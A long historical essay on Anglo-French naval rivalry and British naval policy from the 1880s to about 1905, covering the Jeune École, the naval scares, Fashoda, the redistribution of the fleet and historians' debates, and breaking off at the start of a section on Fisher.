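Theodore Ropp, an American historian of the French navy, thought Aube had foreseen much of the First World War. Canuel summarises the four predictions Ropp drew from the 1882 article: the weaker fleet would stay in port, the stronger fleet would do the same for fear of torpedoes, the only real activity at sea would be attacks on trade, and those attacks would be merciless. The German and British battle fleets did spend most of the war in harbour, while German submarines sank merchant ships without warning. Hervé Coutau-Bégarie, a French strategist, suggested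 that Aube's mistake was perhaps "to be right too early".

The Norwegian historian Arne Røksund takes the basic reasoning of the Jeune École seriously in his 2007 book *The Strategy of the Weak*, especially Grivel's point that France should attack British trade instead of the Royal Navy. He also describes the reply from Lanessan, who thought that a French navy prepared to fight Britain, the strongest opponent, would have nothing to fear from Germany and its allies. That was a sensible objection to Aube, because France had several possible enemies and could not be sure that all would be as vulnerable to commerce raiding as Britain.

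The French plan failed in the 1880s and 1890s because the torpedo boat was too small for the ocean and no minister after Aube stayed long enough to build everything the strategy required. But better boats and longer-serving ministers might not have been enough, because Aube had underestimated how dangerous it would be to make enemies of neutral countries. Germany later had far better boats and a government that stuck to commerce raiding for longer. In April 1917 its submarines helped to sink more than 800,000 tons of shipping, and Britain came close to disaster. But the attacks also helped bring the United States into the war, and escorted convoys then cut the losses.

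Ropp's second prediction was also only half right. Fear of torpedoes kept British battleships away from the German coast, but Britain could still blockade Germany from a distance by guarding the exits from the North Sea. A distant blockade of France would have been harder because France had ports on both the Atlantic and the Mediterranean. Aube's plan for breaking a close blockade might therefore have helped France more than Germany.

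France raised the cost of British supremacy without coming near to matching the British fleet. David Blagden objects that counting alliances misses states' own arms programmes, and the French programme, which was cheap and needed no ally, is a good example. Britain had to pay for destroyers, quick-firing guns and larger blockading squadrons, and keep its battleships farther from enemy ports at night. It would have spent some of this money on ships anyway, and the new cruisers were also useful against Russia. But Britain was paying to meet a threat that France had mostly not yet built. When Parliament approved 42 cruisers in 1889, France had only one that could reach 18 knots.

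## The Franco-Russian combination and the Mediterranean in the 1890s

France was short of fast cruisers in 1889, but it had a strong battle fleet and kept most of it at Toulon, on its Mediterranean coast. The British Mediterranean Fleet used bases about a thousand nautical miles apart at Malta, in the middle of the sea, and Gibraltar, at its western entrance. Toulon lay to the north between them, so a French fleet could attack ships sailing from one to the other. British reinforcements would have to come from the Channel, four or five days from Gibraltar at ten knots, and every battleship sent south weakened the defence of Britain.

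Russia was building a new fleet in the Black Sea, about 2,000 miles from the French base at Toulon. To reach the Mediterranean, it had to pass Constantinople and the Straits (the Bosporus and the Dardanelles). Treaties closed the Straits to foreign warships while the Ottoman Empire was at peace, which kept the Russian fleet in the Black Sea and the British fleet out of it unless the sultan changed his mind or Russia seized Constantinople. The British feared that if either happened, the Russian fleet would join the French and the two together would outnumber their own.

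### The squadrons of 1888 and the Naval Defence Act

In January 1888 British newspapers reported that the French were preparing ships at Toulon. The Admiralty asked the Duke of Edinburgh, who commanded in the Mediterranean, what he would need in a war. He had seven armoured ships and the French had 14. He thought a blockade required three ships for every two in the port, so he needed 21. O’Shea (2017) explains in *The Anatomy of Panic*, a study of Victorian naval scares, that the Admiralty refused because the extra ships would have come from the Channel and home waters. The French were mainly worried about Italy, but they could have used the same ships against Britain.

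France and Russia were not yet allies, but that year Lord Salisbury's Cabinet asked the Admiralty to plan for a war against both. In November three admirals, reporting on the summer manoeuvres, compared the squadrons that Britain and France already had in the Mediterranean, and Oh reprints their figures.

| | British squadron | British reinforcements needed | French squadron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armoured ships | 8 | 9 | 17 |
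| Cruisers | 4 | 13 | 16 |

The reinforcements would only have made the two sides about equal, and would have left 13 of the 22 home battleships behind. The French had 15 armoured ships, excluding two armoured gunboats. By the admirals' ratio of five to three, Britain would have needed 25 for a blockade, and would have had to send 17 of its home battleships. The comparison excluded Russian ships.

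The government responded with the Naval Defence Act of 1889 and made the two-power standard official policy. Lord George Hamilton, the First Lord, had France and Russia in mind but thought it "impolitic" to name either. The Act provided £21.5 million over five years. Eight of its ten battleships belonged to the new *Royal Sovereign* class, the first of which took only two years and eight months to build. The Admiralty had asked for 37 cruisers, and the Cabinet added five.

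Britain could afford this quite easily. The government spread part of the cost over seven years, paying £1.43 million a year into a special account. It had just cut the interest on the national debt, which saved £1.38 million a year.

According to O'Shea, John Beeler thinks the programme was unnecessary, because Britain was already spending as much on its navy as the next two powers together, and that public clamour pushed the Admiralty into it. That is a good argument about the navy as a whole, but much of the money paid for ships and crews far from Europe, which the Duke of Edinburgh could not have used in the first weeks of a war.

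### The Toulon visit and the forecast of 1893

By 1891 France had 20 battleships in the Mediterranean. It reached a political understanding with Russia that year, and they completed their alliance over the next three years. In July 1893 Lord Rosebery, the Foreign Secretary, heard that a Russian squadron would visit Toulon. He asked Earl Spencer, now First Lord, to strengthen the Mediterranean Fleet even if that meant taking ships from the Channel and the Pacific. The fleet had just lost its flagship, the *Victoria*, which sank on 22 June after the *Camperdown* accidentally rammed it during an exercise.

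The Russians arrived in October, and Britain expected some of their ships to stay in the Mediterranean indefinitely. The five ships, most from the Baltic, did not change the balance much, but their visit publicized the new Franco-Russian friendship. At the end of the month William Laird Clowes, a naval journalist, reported in the *Times* that the French Mediterranean fleet had 13 battleships and 38 large torpedo boats.

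The Admiralty was more worried about the next few years. It expected the numbers of first-class battleships to change as follows.

| Year | Britain | France | Russia | France and Russia together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1894–95 | 19 | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| 1895–96 | 19 | 13 | 6 | 19 |
| 1896–97 | 22 | 15 | 9 | 24 |
| 1897–98 | 22 | 18 | 11 | 29 |

The last row exaggerated the danger. Britain had 16 of these ships built and six under construction, or 22 in all without new orders. France and Russia had 24 built and under construction, five fewer than in the forecast. The extra five were probably battleships that the two countries had announced they would begin in 1894. The Admiralty therefore counted its rivals' future orders but none of its own. It also assumed that French yards would finish on time, which they rarely did. But the forecast was a fair warning of what might happen if Britain ordered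 nothing more.

Sir William Harcourt, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, thought the alarm absurd. He pointed out that Britain still led by 19 battleships to 14, and he refused to count the Russian Black Sea Fleet. He argued that if it came out, it would start a war with Germany and Austria-Hungary and bring the Italian fleet in on Britain's side. The admirals agreed that Britain was ahead for the moment, but they did not want to rely on Italy. If they waited for the lead to disappear before ordering battleships, the new ships would arrive about three years late.

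### The Spencer programme and Gladstone's resignation

The admirals gave Spencer two lists. The "minimum" list cost about £23 million and included seven first-class battleships, 30 cruisers and 80 destroyers. The seven battleships matched the shortfall in the last row of the forecast. The "desirable" list had ten battleships and cost £30 million. O'Shea suspects that the admirals offered both because calling the smaller list a minimum would make it harder for the Treasury to cut.

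On 19 December 1893 Harcourt told the Commons that the admirals were satisfied with the navy's strength. They protested in writing the next day. Admiral Fisher, then the Controller, claimed that they had threatened to resign unless Harcourt explained himself. On 21 December Harcourt said that he had meant only the battleships Britain had at that moment.

Gladstone, who was 84 and Prime Minister for the fourth time, became the programme's main opponent. He argued that it would encourage militarism in Europe and might provoke a coalition against Britain. He spoke against it in Cabinet for fifty minutes on 9 January 1894. Rosebery noted afterwards that Gladstone had talked only about the cost of the ships, not the country's needs. Harcourt disliked the programme too, but he said that the Conservatives would pass it if the government fell, and that he could pay for it by reforming the taxes on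 inheritance.

Gladstone offered £2.25 million more than what he considered normal spending, while the Admiralty wanted about £4 million more. Almost none of his ministers supported him. He resigned in early March, officially because of his failing sight and hearing, and Rosebery succeeded him. On 8 March the new Cabinet approved the Spencer programme with all seven battleships, though Oh gives the final number of cruisers as 20.

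### The Dardanelles and the case for leaving the Mediterranean

More battleships did not solve the problem of the Straits. In 1892 the heads of naval and military intelligence advised that the fleet could no longer save Constantinople from a Russian attack unless France was friendly. According to O'Shea, Salisbury then realised how far his policy exceeded what the fleet could support. In March 1894 Admiral Sir Michael Culme-Seymour, commanding in the Mediterranean, reported that the Bosporus was almost undefended and that Russia could easily seize the Straits. He sent a squadron to the eastern Mediterranean whenever the Russians mobilised for exercises, but otherwise kept his ships together to train as one fleet.

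The dispute came to a head in the autumn of 1895. Ottoman forces and mobs were massacring Armenians, and Salisbury, again Prime Minister, wanted to be able to send the fleet to Constantinople to pressure the sultan. George Goschen, the First Lord, and Admiral Sir Frederick Richards, the senior naval lord, objected that the ships would have to pass the forts of the Dardanelles, where the channel narrows to less than a mile, and that the French fleet might then come up behind them. In November the Cabinet sided with the Admiralty.

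British ships had passed the Dardanelles in 1878, but the Ottomans had not fired on them. The admirals' caution in 1895 looks reasonable, since mines and guns defeated a British and French attempt to force the passage in March 1915, though the defences were much stronger by then. The French fleet at Toulon, without leaving port, had helped to stop Britain from coercing a weak state in 1895. This was probably the most important practical effect that the Franco-Russian combination had on British policy.

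Captain J. W. Gambier had already suggested a more drastic solution in an 1893 article in the *Fortnightly Review*. He argued that Britain should sell or exchange its Mediterranean possessions and send its trade round the Cape of Good Hope. Britain could not get enough soldiers to Malta, Gibraltar and Egypt in wartime, he wrote, and the fleet would have to fall back on Gibraltar anyway. O'Shea suspects he was being ironic, but others took the idea seriously. W. T. Stead's *Review of Reviews* agreed that the Mediterranean route would be too dangerous for merchant ships in wartime, but thought that leaving the region would itself cause a war.

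Admiral Cyprian Bridge, the Director of Naval Intelligence, accepted half of Gambier's plan. At a meeting at the Foreign Office in April 1894, he recommended sending trade round the Cape but keeping a fleet in the Mediterranean to match the French and Russians. He also wanted 5,000 soldiers always ready to attack French colonial ports, from which cruisers might raid the longer route.

Bridge's compromise made sense because the fleet did more than protect trade passing through the Mediterranean. As long as it kept the French battleships in Toulon, they could not threaten the Channel or support raiders in the Atlantic. The fleet could have done some of this from Gibraltar, which French ships had to pass to reach the Atlantic. But from there it could not have protected Egypt or stopped the French from meeting the Russians farther east.

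### Fashoda, 1898

The alliance faced its most serious test in the Fashoda crisis. Captain Jean-Baptiste Marchand had reached the fort on the upper Nile in July 1898 with a few French officers and about 120 African soldiers, hoping to gain a bargaining position against the British in Egypt. General Herbert Kitchener arrived on 19 September with gunboats and about 1,500 men, part of a much larger army that had just conquered the northern Sudan. Salisbury demanded that Marchand leave, and in early November France ordered him to withdraw.

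Britain had a clear lead at sea. The year before, the 21 battleships at Spithead alone had outnumbered the 20 of France and Russia combined. Only ten of those 20 were French, although the Admiralty had forecast 15 first-class French battleships for 1896–97. The two figures may rest on different definitions of a battleship, but Oh also finds that French programmes in the 1890s nearly always produced fewer ships than planned.

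On 26 October the Admiralty told its Mediterranean commander, Admiral Sir John Hopkins, how to deal with the two fleets. The French would be short of coal when they reached the eastern Mediterranean. Hopkins could either destroy the Russians there before the French arrived, or join the Channel Squadron and destroy the French first. The Admiralty called any enemy attempt to unite "a very hazardous experiment". The plan depended on finding one enemy fleet before it met the other, which might have been difficult without radio. But the French and Russians would also have needed good timing, over a much greater distance.

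The French navy had hardly planned for a war against Britain. Through most of the 1890s it prepared to fight Germany, Austria-Hungary and especially Italy, even though the Italian naval budget had fallen from 158 million lire in 1888 to 99 million in 1893. According to Oh, Vice-Admiral Barréra, the new commander of France's northern fleet, looked for plans for a war with Britain in October 1897 and found none. The navy minister drew one up the following April, after talks with Britain over the Niger broke down, but nobody examined it thoroughly.

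The French navy could not expect much help from Russia either. In 1892 the French naval staff had advised that even in a war with Germany and its allies, Russia could do little more than create a diversion in the Baltic. By November 1898 the staff had reached a similar conclusion about a war with Britain. Russian battleships were slower than French ones and very different from one another, and they were divided between the Baltic and the Black Sea.

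France had several reasons to give way besides its weakness at sea. Marchand was hopelessly outnumbered, and Russia did not want to fight over the Nile. The Dreyfus affair, a quarrel over a Jewish officer wrongly convicted of treason, was dividing the country, and the government fell in late October. Most French generals still regarded Germany as the main enemy.

Kitchener's army decided who would hold Fashoda, but the Royal Navy made it dangerous for France to widen the conflict. Historians have better evidence of the navy's effect here than in most Victorian crises, because French records show officers looking for a way to fight Britain and not finding one. However, the staff finished its study of Russian help at about the time Marchand received his orders, so the study may have confirmed the decision more than caused it.

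### Marder, Seligmann and the quality of the two fleets

In *The Anatomy of British Sea Power* (1940), the American historian Arthur Marder attributed the British alarm mainly to ships, money and foreign threats. British spending on new ships had fallen from £3.6 million in 1885–86 to £2.5 million in 1888–89, while French spending had risen from £1.3 million to almost £2.2 million, so Marder thought the scare of 1888 was inevitable. He traced the scare of 1893 to Clowes's reports from Toulon. O'Shea objects that this is too simple, because officers, journalists and chambers of commerce had to organise before the figures could change policy. That explains how the campaigners won, but O'Shea deliberately leaves aside whether they were right about the danger.

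In *The Franco-Russian Naval Threat in British Naval Thinking, 1899-1906* (2012), Matthew Seligmann answers historians such as Jon Sumida and Nicholas Lambert, who argue that France and Russia, not Germany, remained the Admiralty's main concern until about 1906. Seligmann accepts that France and Russia were Britain's chief political rivals at the start of the twentieth century, but he finds that the Admiralty had a low opinion of their navies and expected to beat them.

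By September 1900 Admiral Reginald Custance, the Director of Naval Intelligence, had decided that the Russian navy was "an artificial production" that could not survive a long struggle at sea. He even hoped that the Black Sea Fleet would come out so that Britain could destroy it. British naval attachés also sent home damning reports on the fleet. Captain Charles Ottley reported in 1902 that it needed new guns and probably new boilers. A year later his successor wrote that it spent eight months of the year laid up and did little sea work in the other four.

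The reports on France were more positive and praised the training of its sailors. But frequent changes of minister had left even ships of the same class different from one another. French cruisers also had too short a range for long raids on trade. The two allies had little confidence in their chances together. The French naval staff expected the Russian squadrons to "weigh down and paralyze" its own, and a Russian admiral thought it best to avoid joint operations unless he knew the French plans and tactics.

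British commanders in the Mediterranean were much less confident. In April 1898 Hopkins called his fleet "barely enough" if Russia joined France. Fisher, who succeeded him in 1899, claimed that the Mediterranean and Channel battleships together could deal only with the French at Toulon, and asked for eight or nine more. Lord Selborne, the First Lord from 1900, complained that Fisher's calculations left out Britain's assets and its enemies' liabilities. Seligmann thinks the commanders exaggerated because they were responsible for one sea, while the Admiralty had to provide for every sea. As evidence, he points out that Fisher was much calmer about France and Russia after becoming head of the navy in 1904.

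This is persuasive, but the Admiralty may have believed the optimistic reports partly because it did not have enough ships to satisfy every commander. On the other hand, it had a reason to exaggerate foreign strength when it wanted money from Parliament, which makes its private confidence more believable. Admiral Lord Charles Beresford had proposed, out of chivalry, to fight a Russian squadron with only half his ships. In 1905 Ottley, by then Director of Naval Intelligence, did not doubt that half would be enough, but he feared that taxpayers would ask why they were paying for the rest.

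Seligmann's evidence does not show that the alarm of 1893 was foolish. Nearly all of it dates from 1898 or later, and he accepts that the Admiralty was seriously worried about Russia until the mid-1890s, when it had little reliable information. Britain had also become stronger since 1893. When Selborne wrote in March 1901 that Britain "ought certainly to defeat France and Russia", he was counting on a fleet that included the 17 battleships of the 1889 and 1894 programmes.

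## British withdrawals from distant waters, 1895 to 1905

In January 1901 Selborne told the Cabinet that trying to equal the three largest navies together would be hopeless. He counted on beating France and Russia, but not a third navy at the same time. Britain therefore needed the United States and Japan, which were both building modern fleets, to stay friendly or at least neutral. Between 1895 and 1905 it gave way to the Americans in several disputes, allied with Japan, settled its main quarrels with France, and brought most of its battleships closer to home.

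### The Caribbean and the canal

Venezuela and the colony of British Guiana had long disputed their border. In July 1895 Richard Olney, the American Secretary of State, demanded that Britain submit the whole dispute to arbitration. He cited the Monroe Doctrine, the American policy of opposing European expansion in the Americas. Salisbury refused. In December President Grover Cleveland proposed that an American commission determine the border and that the United States then resist any British attempt to cross it. The British Cabinet decided in January 1896 to negotiate.

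The American fleet, with one first-class battleship in service, the *Indiana*, and two smaller ones, was too small to explain this decision. But the Admiralty had forecast that France and Russia together would match Britain in first-class battleships that year, so Britain could not safely send many ships across the Atlantic. Germany was also a new worry, because its emperor had just congratulated the Boers of the Transvaal on defeating a British raid.

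Britain lost little land. The treaty of 1897 protected settlements at least fifty years old, and in 1899 the arbitrators awarded Britain about nine tenths of the disputed territory. But Britain had accepted that the United States could intervene in a British quarrel with another American country.

Britain made a larger concession over the Central American canal. Under a treaty of 1850, neither Britain nor the United States could fortify or have sole control of such a canal. In 1900 the two governments agreed that the United States could build one alone but not fortify it. The US Senate demanded changes, which Britain rejected. The Hay-Pauncefote treaty of November 1901 replaced the 1850 treaty and left out the ban on fortifications, but Britain retained a guarantee that ships of all nations would pay the same charges.

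A canal would shorten the voyage from New York to San Francisco by about 8,000 nautical miles and let the United States unite its Atlantic and Pacific fleets quickly. Selborne understood the danger, and in April 1901 he wrote to Lord Curzon, the Viceroy of India, that the Americans could afford to build a navy larger than Britain's and that he would avoid any quarrel with them if he could.

*Surrendering supremacy in the Western Hemisphere*, a thesis on Anglo-American relations from 1895 to 1905, concludes that Britain was the weaker power in the region and had no choice but to yield. This is fair if it means that Britain could not fight the United States while guarding against France and Russia, but it is too strong for 1895, when Britain had far more battleships than the United States and chose to keep them elsewhere. The thesis also cites the Alaskan boundary settlement of 1903, in which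 the British member of the tribunal sided with the three Americans against the two Canadians. Canada bore much of the loss, which made it easier for London to give way.

### Japan and East Asia

In September 1901 Selborne compared the fleets in East Asia for the Cabinet. Britain had four first-class battleships there, and he expected France and Russia to have nine. Britain and Japan together would have eleven. He argued that no success in Chinese waters could make up for a defeat in the Channel and the Mediterranean, but that if Britain won in Europe it could survive even serious losses in China. An alliance with Japan would let Britain protect its position in Asia without taking ships from European waters.

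Under the treaty of 30 January 1902, if either ally went to war with one power over its interests in China or Korea, the other would stay neutral unless a second power joined the enemy, in which case it would fight. Britain was thus unlikely to have to fight Russia on Japan's behalf unless France joined the war, and France had good reason not to. Chapman and Nish (2004) add that Selborne's support for the alliance depended on close relations with Theodore Roosevelt's administration.

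The alliance with Japan did not immediately release British ships. In notes accompanying the treaty, each country said it would try to keep a naval force available in East Asia that was superior to any third power's. Britain had five battleships on the China Station at the end of 1904, one more than Selborne had counted in 1901. They left between August and October 1905, after Japan had destroyed the Russian fleet they were there to counter, without Britain having to fight.

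### France and the Mediterranean

The Anglo-French agreement of April 1904, later called the Entente Cordiale, dealt mainly with colonies. France stopped obstructing British rule in Egypt, and Britain gave France a free hand in Morocco. France also agreed to keep the Moroccan coast opposite Gibraltar unfortified, which protected the British route into the Mediterranean. The two countries promised each other diplomatic support in carrying out these terms, but not military help.

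Eyre Crowe, a Foreign Office official, explained in his *Memorandum on the present state of British Relations with France and Germany* (1907) that an understanding between Britain and France would remove one serious danger if either quarrelled with another power. He denied that France, with its Russian ally collapsing, had signed the agreement mainly to get help against Germany. He pointed out that the Russo-Japanese War was only two months old when the two governments signed, and that nobody then expected Russia's complete defeat. Crowe was defending his own department's policy, but the dates support him.

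This agreement made Britain less likely to need a fleet in the Mediterranean to fight France, though Britain surrendered no part of that sea. Eight months later the Admiralty announced that it would keep fewer battleships there.

### The redistribution of December 1904

In March 1903 an Admiralty spokesman told the Commons, according to Hansard, that the navy was using its new ships for "strengthening the squadrons throughout the world". Yet the Admiralty was also under pressure to save money. Naval estimates rose from £20.9 million in 1897–98 to £36.8 million in 1904–05. In February 1903 Selborne wrote that his colleagues should start with a sovereign and ask "how much can we squeeze out of it", instead of designing an ideal plan and then looking for the money.

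Concentrating the fleet was already official doctrine. In a confidential *Memorandum on Sea-Power and the Principles involved in it*, prepared for the colonial premiers in 1902, the Admiralty explained that most British battleships were in European waters because the French and German fleets were there. The ships in China only had to hold the enemy in check while the main fleets fought elsewhere. The Admiralty expected enemies to threaten distant trade, hoping to make Britain divide its fleet.

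Selborne took this reasoning further in *Distribution and Mobilization of the Fleet* (1904). The Home Fleet became the Channel Fleet, and the old Channel Fleet became the Atlantic Fleet, based at Gibraltar. The table shows the number of battleships in each fleet, using the totals and ship dates in Watson's *From Imperial Policeman to North Sea Battle Fleet*. The 1904 figure for the old Channel Fleet is one higher than Watson's because it includes the *Mars*, which is missing from his list for that period.

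| Fleet | Autumn 1904 | January 1905 | Early 1907 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home, then Channel | 8 | 12 | 18 |
| Old Channel, then Atlantic | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Mediterranean | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| China | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 33 | 33 | 35 |

The Channel and Atlantic fleets had about half of these battleships in autumn 1904 and more than three quarters by early 1907. The cut in the Mediterranean was smaller than it looks, because the Atlantic Fleet's eight ships could sail east from Gibraltar and bring the Mediterranean total to 16. They could instead go north and give Britain 20 at home.

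The Admiralty planned to give 16 of its 22 available armoured cruisers to the three western fleets and the other six to a combined force for China, Australia and the East Indies. Squadrons based in Europe would go wherever the Admiralty ordered them by telegraph. At 15 knots a squadron would need about eleven days to reach Jamaica from Plymouth and almost a month to reach Hong Kong, not counting stops for coal.

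The navy closed three stations in the Americas. Watson lists six cruisers on the North America and West Indies Station in early 1904. That autumn the navy replaced the station with a squadron that visited from Britain, though some of the cruisers stayed into 1905. By May 1906 the visiting squadron included three armoured cruisers, so the ships in the Caribbean were sometimes stronger than before but were there less often. The navy also closed the South American station. Watson dates the end of the Pacific station to October 1903, but the navy closed it in March 1905, and his own list shows the cruiser *Grafton* there until that year. Britain then had only a couple of sloops on the Pacific coast of the Americas.

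Fisher, who had just become head of the navy, brought crews home unusually quickly. In October 1904 the Russian fleet, on its way to fight Japan, fired on British trawlers in the North Sea. Prince Louis of Battenberg, then head of naval intelligence, later recalled that Fisher used the crisis to telegraph overseas commanders that war with Russia was imminent and that they were to take their sloops and gunboats out of service at once and send the crews home. Fisher needed the men for reserve ships, which would now keep about two fifths of a full crew permanently aboard so that they could mobilise faster.

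The reforms cut the naval estimates by about £3.5 million. Watson attributes the whole movement of ships towards home up to 1913 to the growth of the German fleet. But the committee under Battenberg that planned the 1904 changes considered two likely pairs of enemies, first Germany and Russia, then France and Russia. It also wanted to save money, so it would have had reason to bring the small ships home even without a German threat.

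### How ministers measured decline

Friedberg (1988), an American political scientist, calls the naval chapter of *The Weary Titan* "The Surrender of Worldwide Supremacy". The book's title comes from Joseph Chamberlain, the Colonial Secretary, who told the colonial premiers in 1902 that "the weary Titan" was staggering under the weight of its fate. Friedberg wanted to know how a government discovers that it is losing power. He found that British ministers had no single measure of power and argued separately about trade, money, ships and soldiers.

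Chamberlain judged Britain's trade by its exports. In 1903 he complained that they had risen only from £256 million in 1872 to £278 million in 1902, while the population had grown much faster. His opponents replied that 1872 had been an exceptional boom year. Prices had also fallen since then, so the quantity of goods exported had grown far more than their value. Later estimates support his general worry, putting Britain's share of world manufacturing at 22.9 per cent in 1880 and 18.5 per cent in 1900. But ministers did not have those estimates, and they could not work out from export figures how many battleships Britain could afford.

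The Treasury was concerned about taxes and debt. Income tax had risen from eight pence to fifteen pence in the pound during the Boer War, and the government had borrowed heavily. In January 1901 the Chancellor, Sir Michael Hicks Beach, protested that he had approved almost every naval request for five and a half years and could not accept another £2.75 million. Otte, in *British World Policy and the Projection of Global Power, c.1830–1960*, quotes a warning from April 1904 by Austen Chamberlain, Joseph's son, who had become Chancellor in 1903, that the country's finances were "inadequate to do all that we should desire" for imperial defence.

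The Admiralty compared its battleship numbers with those of the next two largest navies, while the War Office counted the soldiers it would need to defend India. Friedberg's main objection to the naval measure is that it left out where the ships were and which navies Britain had stopped counting. Britain could match France and Russia in total while losing its superiority in the Caribbean and East Asia. In Friedberg's view, ministers gave up worldwide supremacy through a series of separate decisions without ever considering their combined effect.

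Friedberg is right that nobody turned warnings about British power into a full reassessment of it, but Selborne at least had noticed the change at sea. He recognised in 1901 that Britain could not match three navies and that the Americans could outbuild it, and he told the Cabinet that November that British strength rested on both the navy and the country's credit. Ministers did work separately, and the Committee of Imperial Defence, which Balfour created in 1902 to bring naval, military and foreign policy together, had no permanent secretary until 1904.

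### The case that Britain made good bargains

The Canadian historian Keith Neilson thought this whole account began from a mistaken assumption. Neilson (1991), in *Greatly Exaggerated*, calls Britain's decline before 1914 a myth. In his view, historians who knew what happened after 1945 had looked for the start of the decline too early, and Britain before 1914 was still the only power with interests, bases and influence around the world. Gordon Martel, writing in the same issue of the *International History Review*, objected to calculating a country's power from its industrial output, because what it can achieve also depends on what it wants and who opposes it.

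Otte agrees with Neilson but adds that historians have exaggerated Britain's earlier dominance too. If Britain had never been supreme everywhere, it had less to lose by 1905. Fuller's work on the American Civil War gives some support to this, because British officers had doubted their command of American waters forty years earlier.

The terms Britain obtained are the best evidence for Neilson and Martel. Britain kept most of the disputed land in Guiana, and its ships would pay the same canal charges as American ones. Japan checked Russia at almost no cost to Britain. In 1904 Britain secured its position in Egypt by dropping its objections to French influence in Morocco, which Britain did not control. These agreements also reduced the number of enemies the navy might have to fight, which was cheaper than building more ships.

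Otte's evidence also weakens the claim that Britain could not afford anything better. He points out that its political class was reluctant to tax the country's wealth more heavily. In 1908 the Chancellor, David Lloyd George, told the German ambassador that he was ready to spend £100 million, almost three times the naval estimates of 1904–05, to keep Britain's naval lead. He may have been bluffing, but the limit on spending was partly political.

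Even so, good terms do not prove that Britain negotiated from strength. It accepted American fortifications on the canal after first refusing them, and the Americans gave little in return. Francis Bertie, a senior Foreign Office official, warned in November 1901 that departing from a policy of limited commitments abroad would sacrifice Britain's "liberty to pursue a British world policy". Less than three months later, Britain signed a treaty that could oblige it to fight on Japan's side.

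### Retrenchment

Political scientists would call much of this retrenchment, in which a state deliberately cuts its commitments to fit its means. Many of them used to think it dangerous, because allies might lose confidence and enemies might attack. In *Graceful Decline?*, MacDonald and Parent (2011) compared 18 cases of great powers in sharp relative decline since 1870. They found that such states often retrenched, that retrenchment often worked, and that the speed of the decline helped to explain how far a state cut back. According to *Resurrecting Retrenchment*, a Belfer Center summary of their findings, declining states generally pass burdens to allies, cut military spending and avoid disputes that could lead to fighting.

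Britain fits two parts of this description, since it relied on Japan in East Asia and avoided a fight with the United States. But its naval estimates rose by about three quarters between 1897–98 and 1904–05, when it made most of these agreements, and it began to save money only after the redistribution.

MacDonald and Parent's dates also fit these withdrawals awkwardly. Their book, *Twilight of the Titans* (2018), examines British decline in 1872 and 1908, and they call the chapter on 1908 "A hegemon wakes up". By then Britain had already closed the stations and brought the battleships home from China. In a friendly review, *Decline or Renewal?* (2019), Zelikow explains that they identify decline only by changes in gross domestic product (GDP) relative to other great powers. He would rather start from the years when a country's leaders were seriously debating its decline, and he gives the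 gloom of the Boer War as an example that their measure misses. Kyle Haynes had raised a similar objection in *Decline and Retrenchment* (Thompson, Haynes and colleagues, 2012). MacDonald and Parent replied that GDP is objective and that other measures do not work across different periods and countries.

Zelikow's approach suits the British case better, because Selborne and Hicks Beach were responding to budgets and foreign shipbuilding, not to GDP estimates that economists made decades later. It would also strengthen MacDonald and Parent's general conclusion by adding a decade in which Britain reduced its commitments without being attacked. But it does not resolve Friedberg's objection to their argument. If retrenchment has to be deliberate, someone must have decided on it, and Britain made its agreements with Washington, Tokyo and Paris separately, without a common plan.

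### Supremacy with other powers' consent

Friedberg and Neilson disagree less about what Britain did than about what to call the result. British merchant ships used the Caribbean and the China Sea as freely in 1906 as in 1895. But in 1895 Britain had a stronger fleet than the United States or Japan, and could in principle have insisted on using those waters. By 1906 it depended much more on American and Japanese goodwill. Whether Britain was still supreme depends on whether supremacy means only being able to use the sea, or being able to use it against the will of any local power. Britain still had the first ability, but it had lost the second in American waters and was losing it in East Asia, at least while it also had to guard against European powers.

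Selborne's 1904 paper fits both readings. He was aware of Britain's rivals, writing that only the American people's willingness to pay would limit the size of their navy and that Japan's navy had proved itself in war. Yet he presented the new arrangement as a more efficient use of British strength and did not say that Britain had given anything up. Some Berlin newspapers thought he was extending Britain's claims. According to Papers Past's *The Army and Navy The New Squadrons*, the *North German Gazette* called Britain's claim to universal supremacy at sea indefensible and obsolete.

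The Spectator (1904) defended leaving the American fleet out of the calculation. It argued that a war between Britain and the United States would be a civil war, and "against civil wars it is impossible to prepare". It also thought Britain would have enough warning of a hostile American alliance to move its ships. Battenberg's committee likewise assumed that the United States would stay friendly. This judgement about American intentions was reasonable and proved correct, but it does not show that Britain could have beaten the American navy.

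The Spectator's better argument was that a navy protects distant coasts by destroying the enemy's main fleet, wherever it is. The First World War tested this in the waters Britain had left. After Japan entered the war in August 1914, a German squadron crossed the Pacific to South America. On 1 November it sank two British armoured cruisers off Coronel in Chile, killing about 1,600 men. The Admiralty sent two battlecruisers from home, and five weeks later they led a force that destroyed most of the German squadron off the Falkland Islands. Britain could still win in distant waters by sending ships from a concentrated fleet, although they came too late to prevent the defeat at Coronel. This was possible partly because the Japanese navy was hunting the same Germans and the American navy was neutral.

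## Whether Fisher gave up battleship supremacy for flotilla defence

The two battlecruisers that won at the Falklands were a type of ship that Admiral Sir John Fisher had introduced nine years earlier. A battlecruiser carried a battleship's guns but had thinner armour and more speed. Some historians believe Fisher wanted battlecruisers to replace battleships on the oceans, and torpedo craft to replace them in home waters. If they are right, Fisher thought the battle fleet he headed, the largest in the world, was becoming obsolete.

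### Fisher and Marder's account

Fisher joined the navy in 1854, aged 13. While he commanded in the Mediterranean, a group of younger reformers gathered around him. According to an article published by the U.S. Naval Institute (1942), they feared that a naval war would find the fleet as unprepared as the Boer War had found the army. Fisher was First Sea Lord, the new title of the navy's professional head, from October 1904 to January 1910.

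As First Sea Lord, Fisher scrapped old ships, brought squadrons home and ordered the *Dreadnought*. Earlier British battleships had four heavy guns and a mixture of lighter ones. The *Dreadnought* had ten heavy guns, and its steam turbines gave it a speed of 21 knots, about three more than most battleships.

Fisher was a brilliant advocate but an unreliable source on his own policy. He changed his arguments to suit his audience, and he boasted that he had never explained himself and did not intend to. His letters can therefore support very different accounts of that policy.

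Arthur Marder, the historian of the naval scares of the 1890s, gave the standard account in *From the Dreadnought to Scapa Flow* (1961–70). He argued that Fisher saw Germany becoming the main enemy and wanted a cheaper navy that was ready to fight at once. Fisher therefore built dreadnoughts and concentrated them in the North Sea, where they kept the German fleet confined for most of the First World War. In this account, British supremacy still depended on battleships. Marder did not accept the popular story that Fisher built the *Dreadnought* to hobble German expansion. Buckey (2013) points out in *Forging the Shaft of the Spear of Victory* that Marder found "not a scrap of evidence" for it.

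### Sumida on money and gunnery

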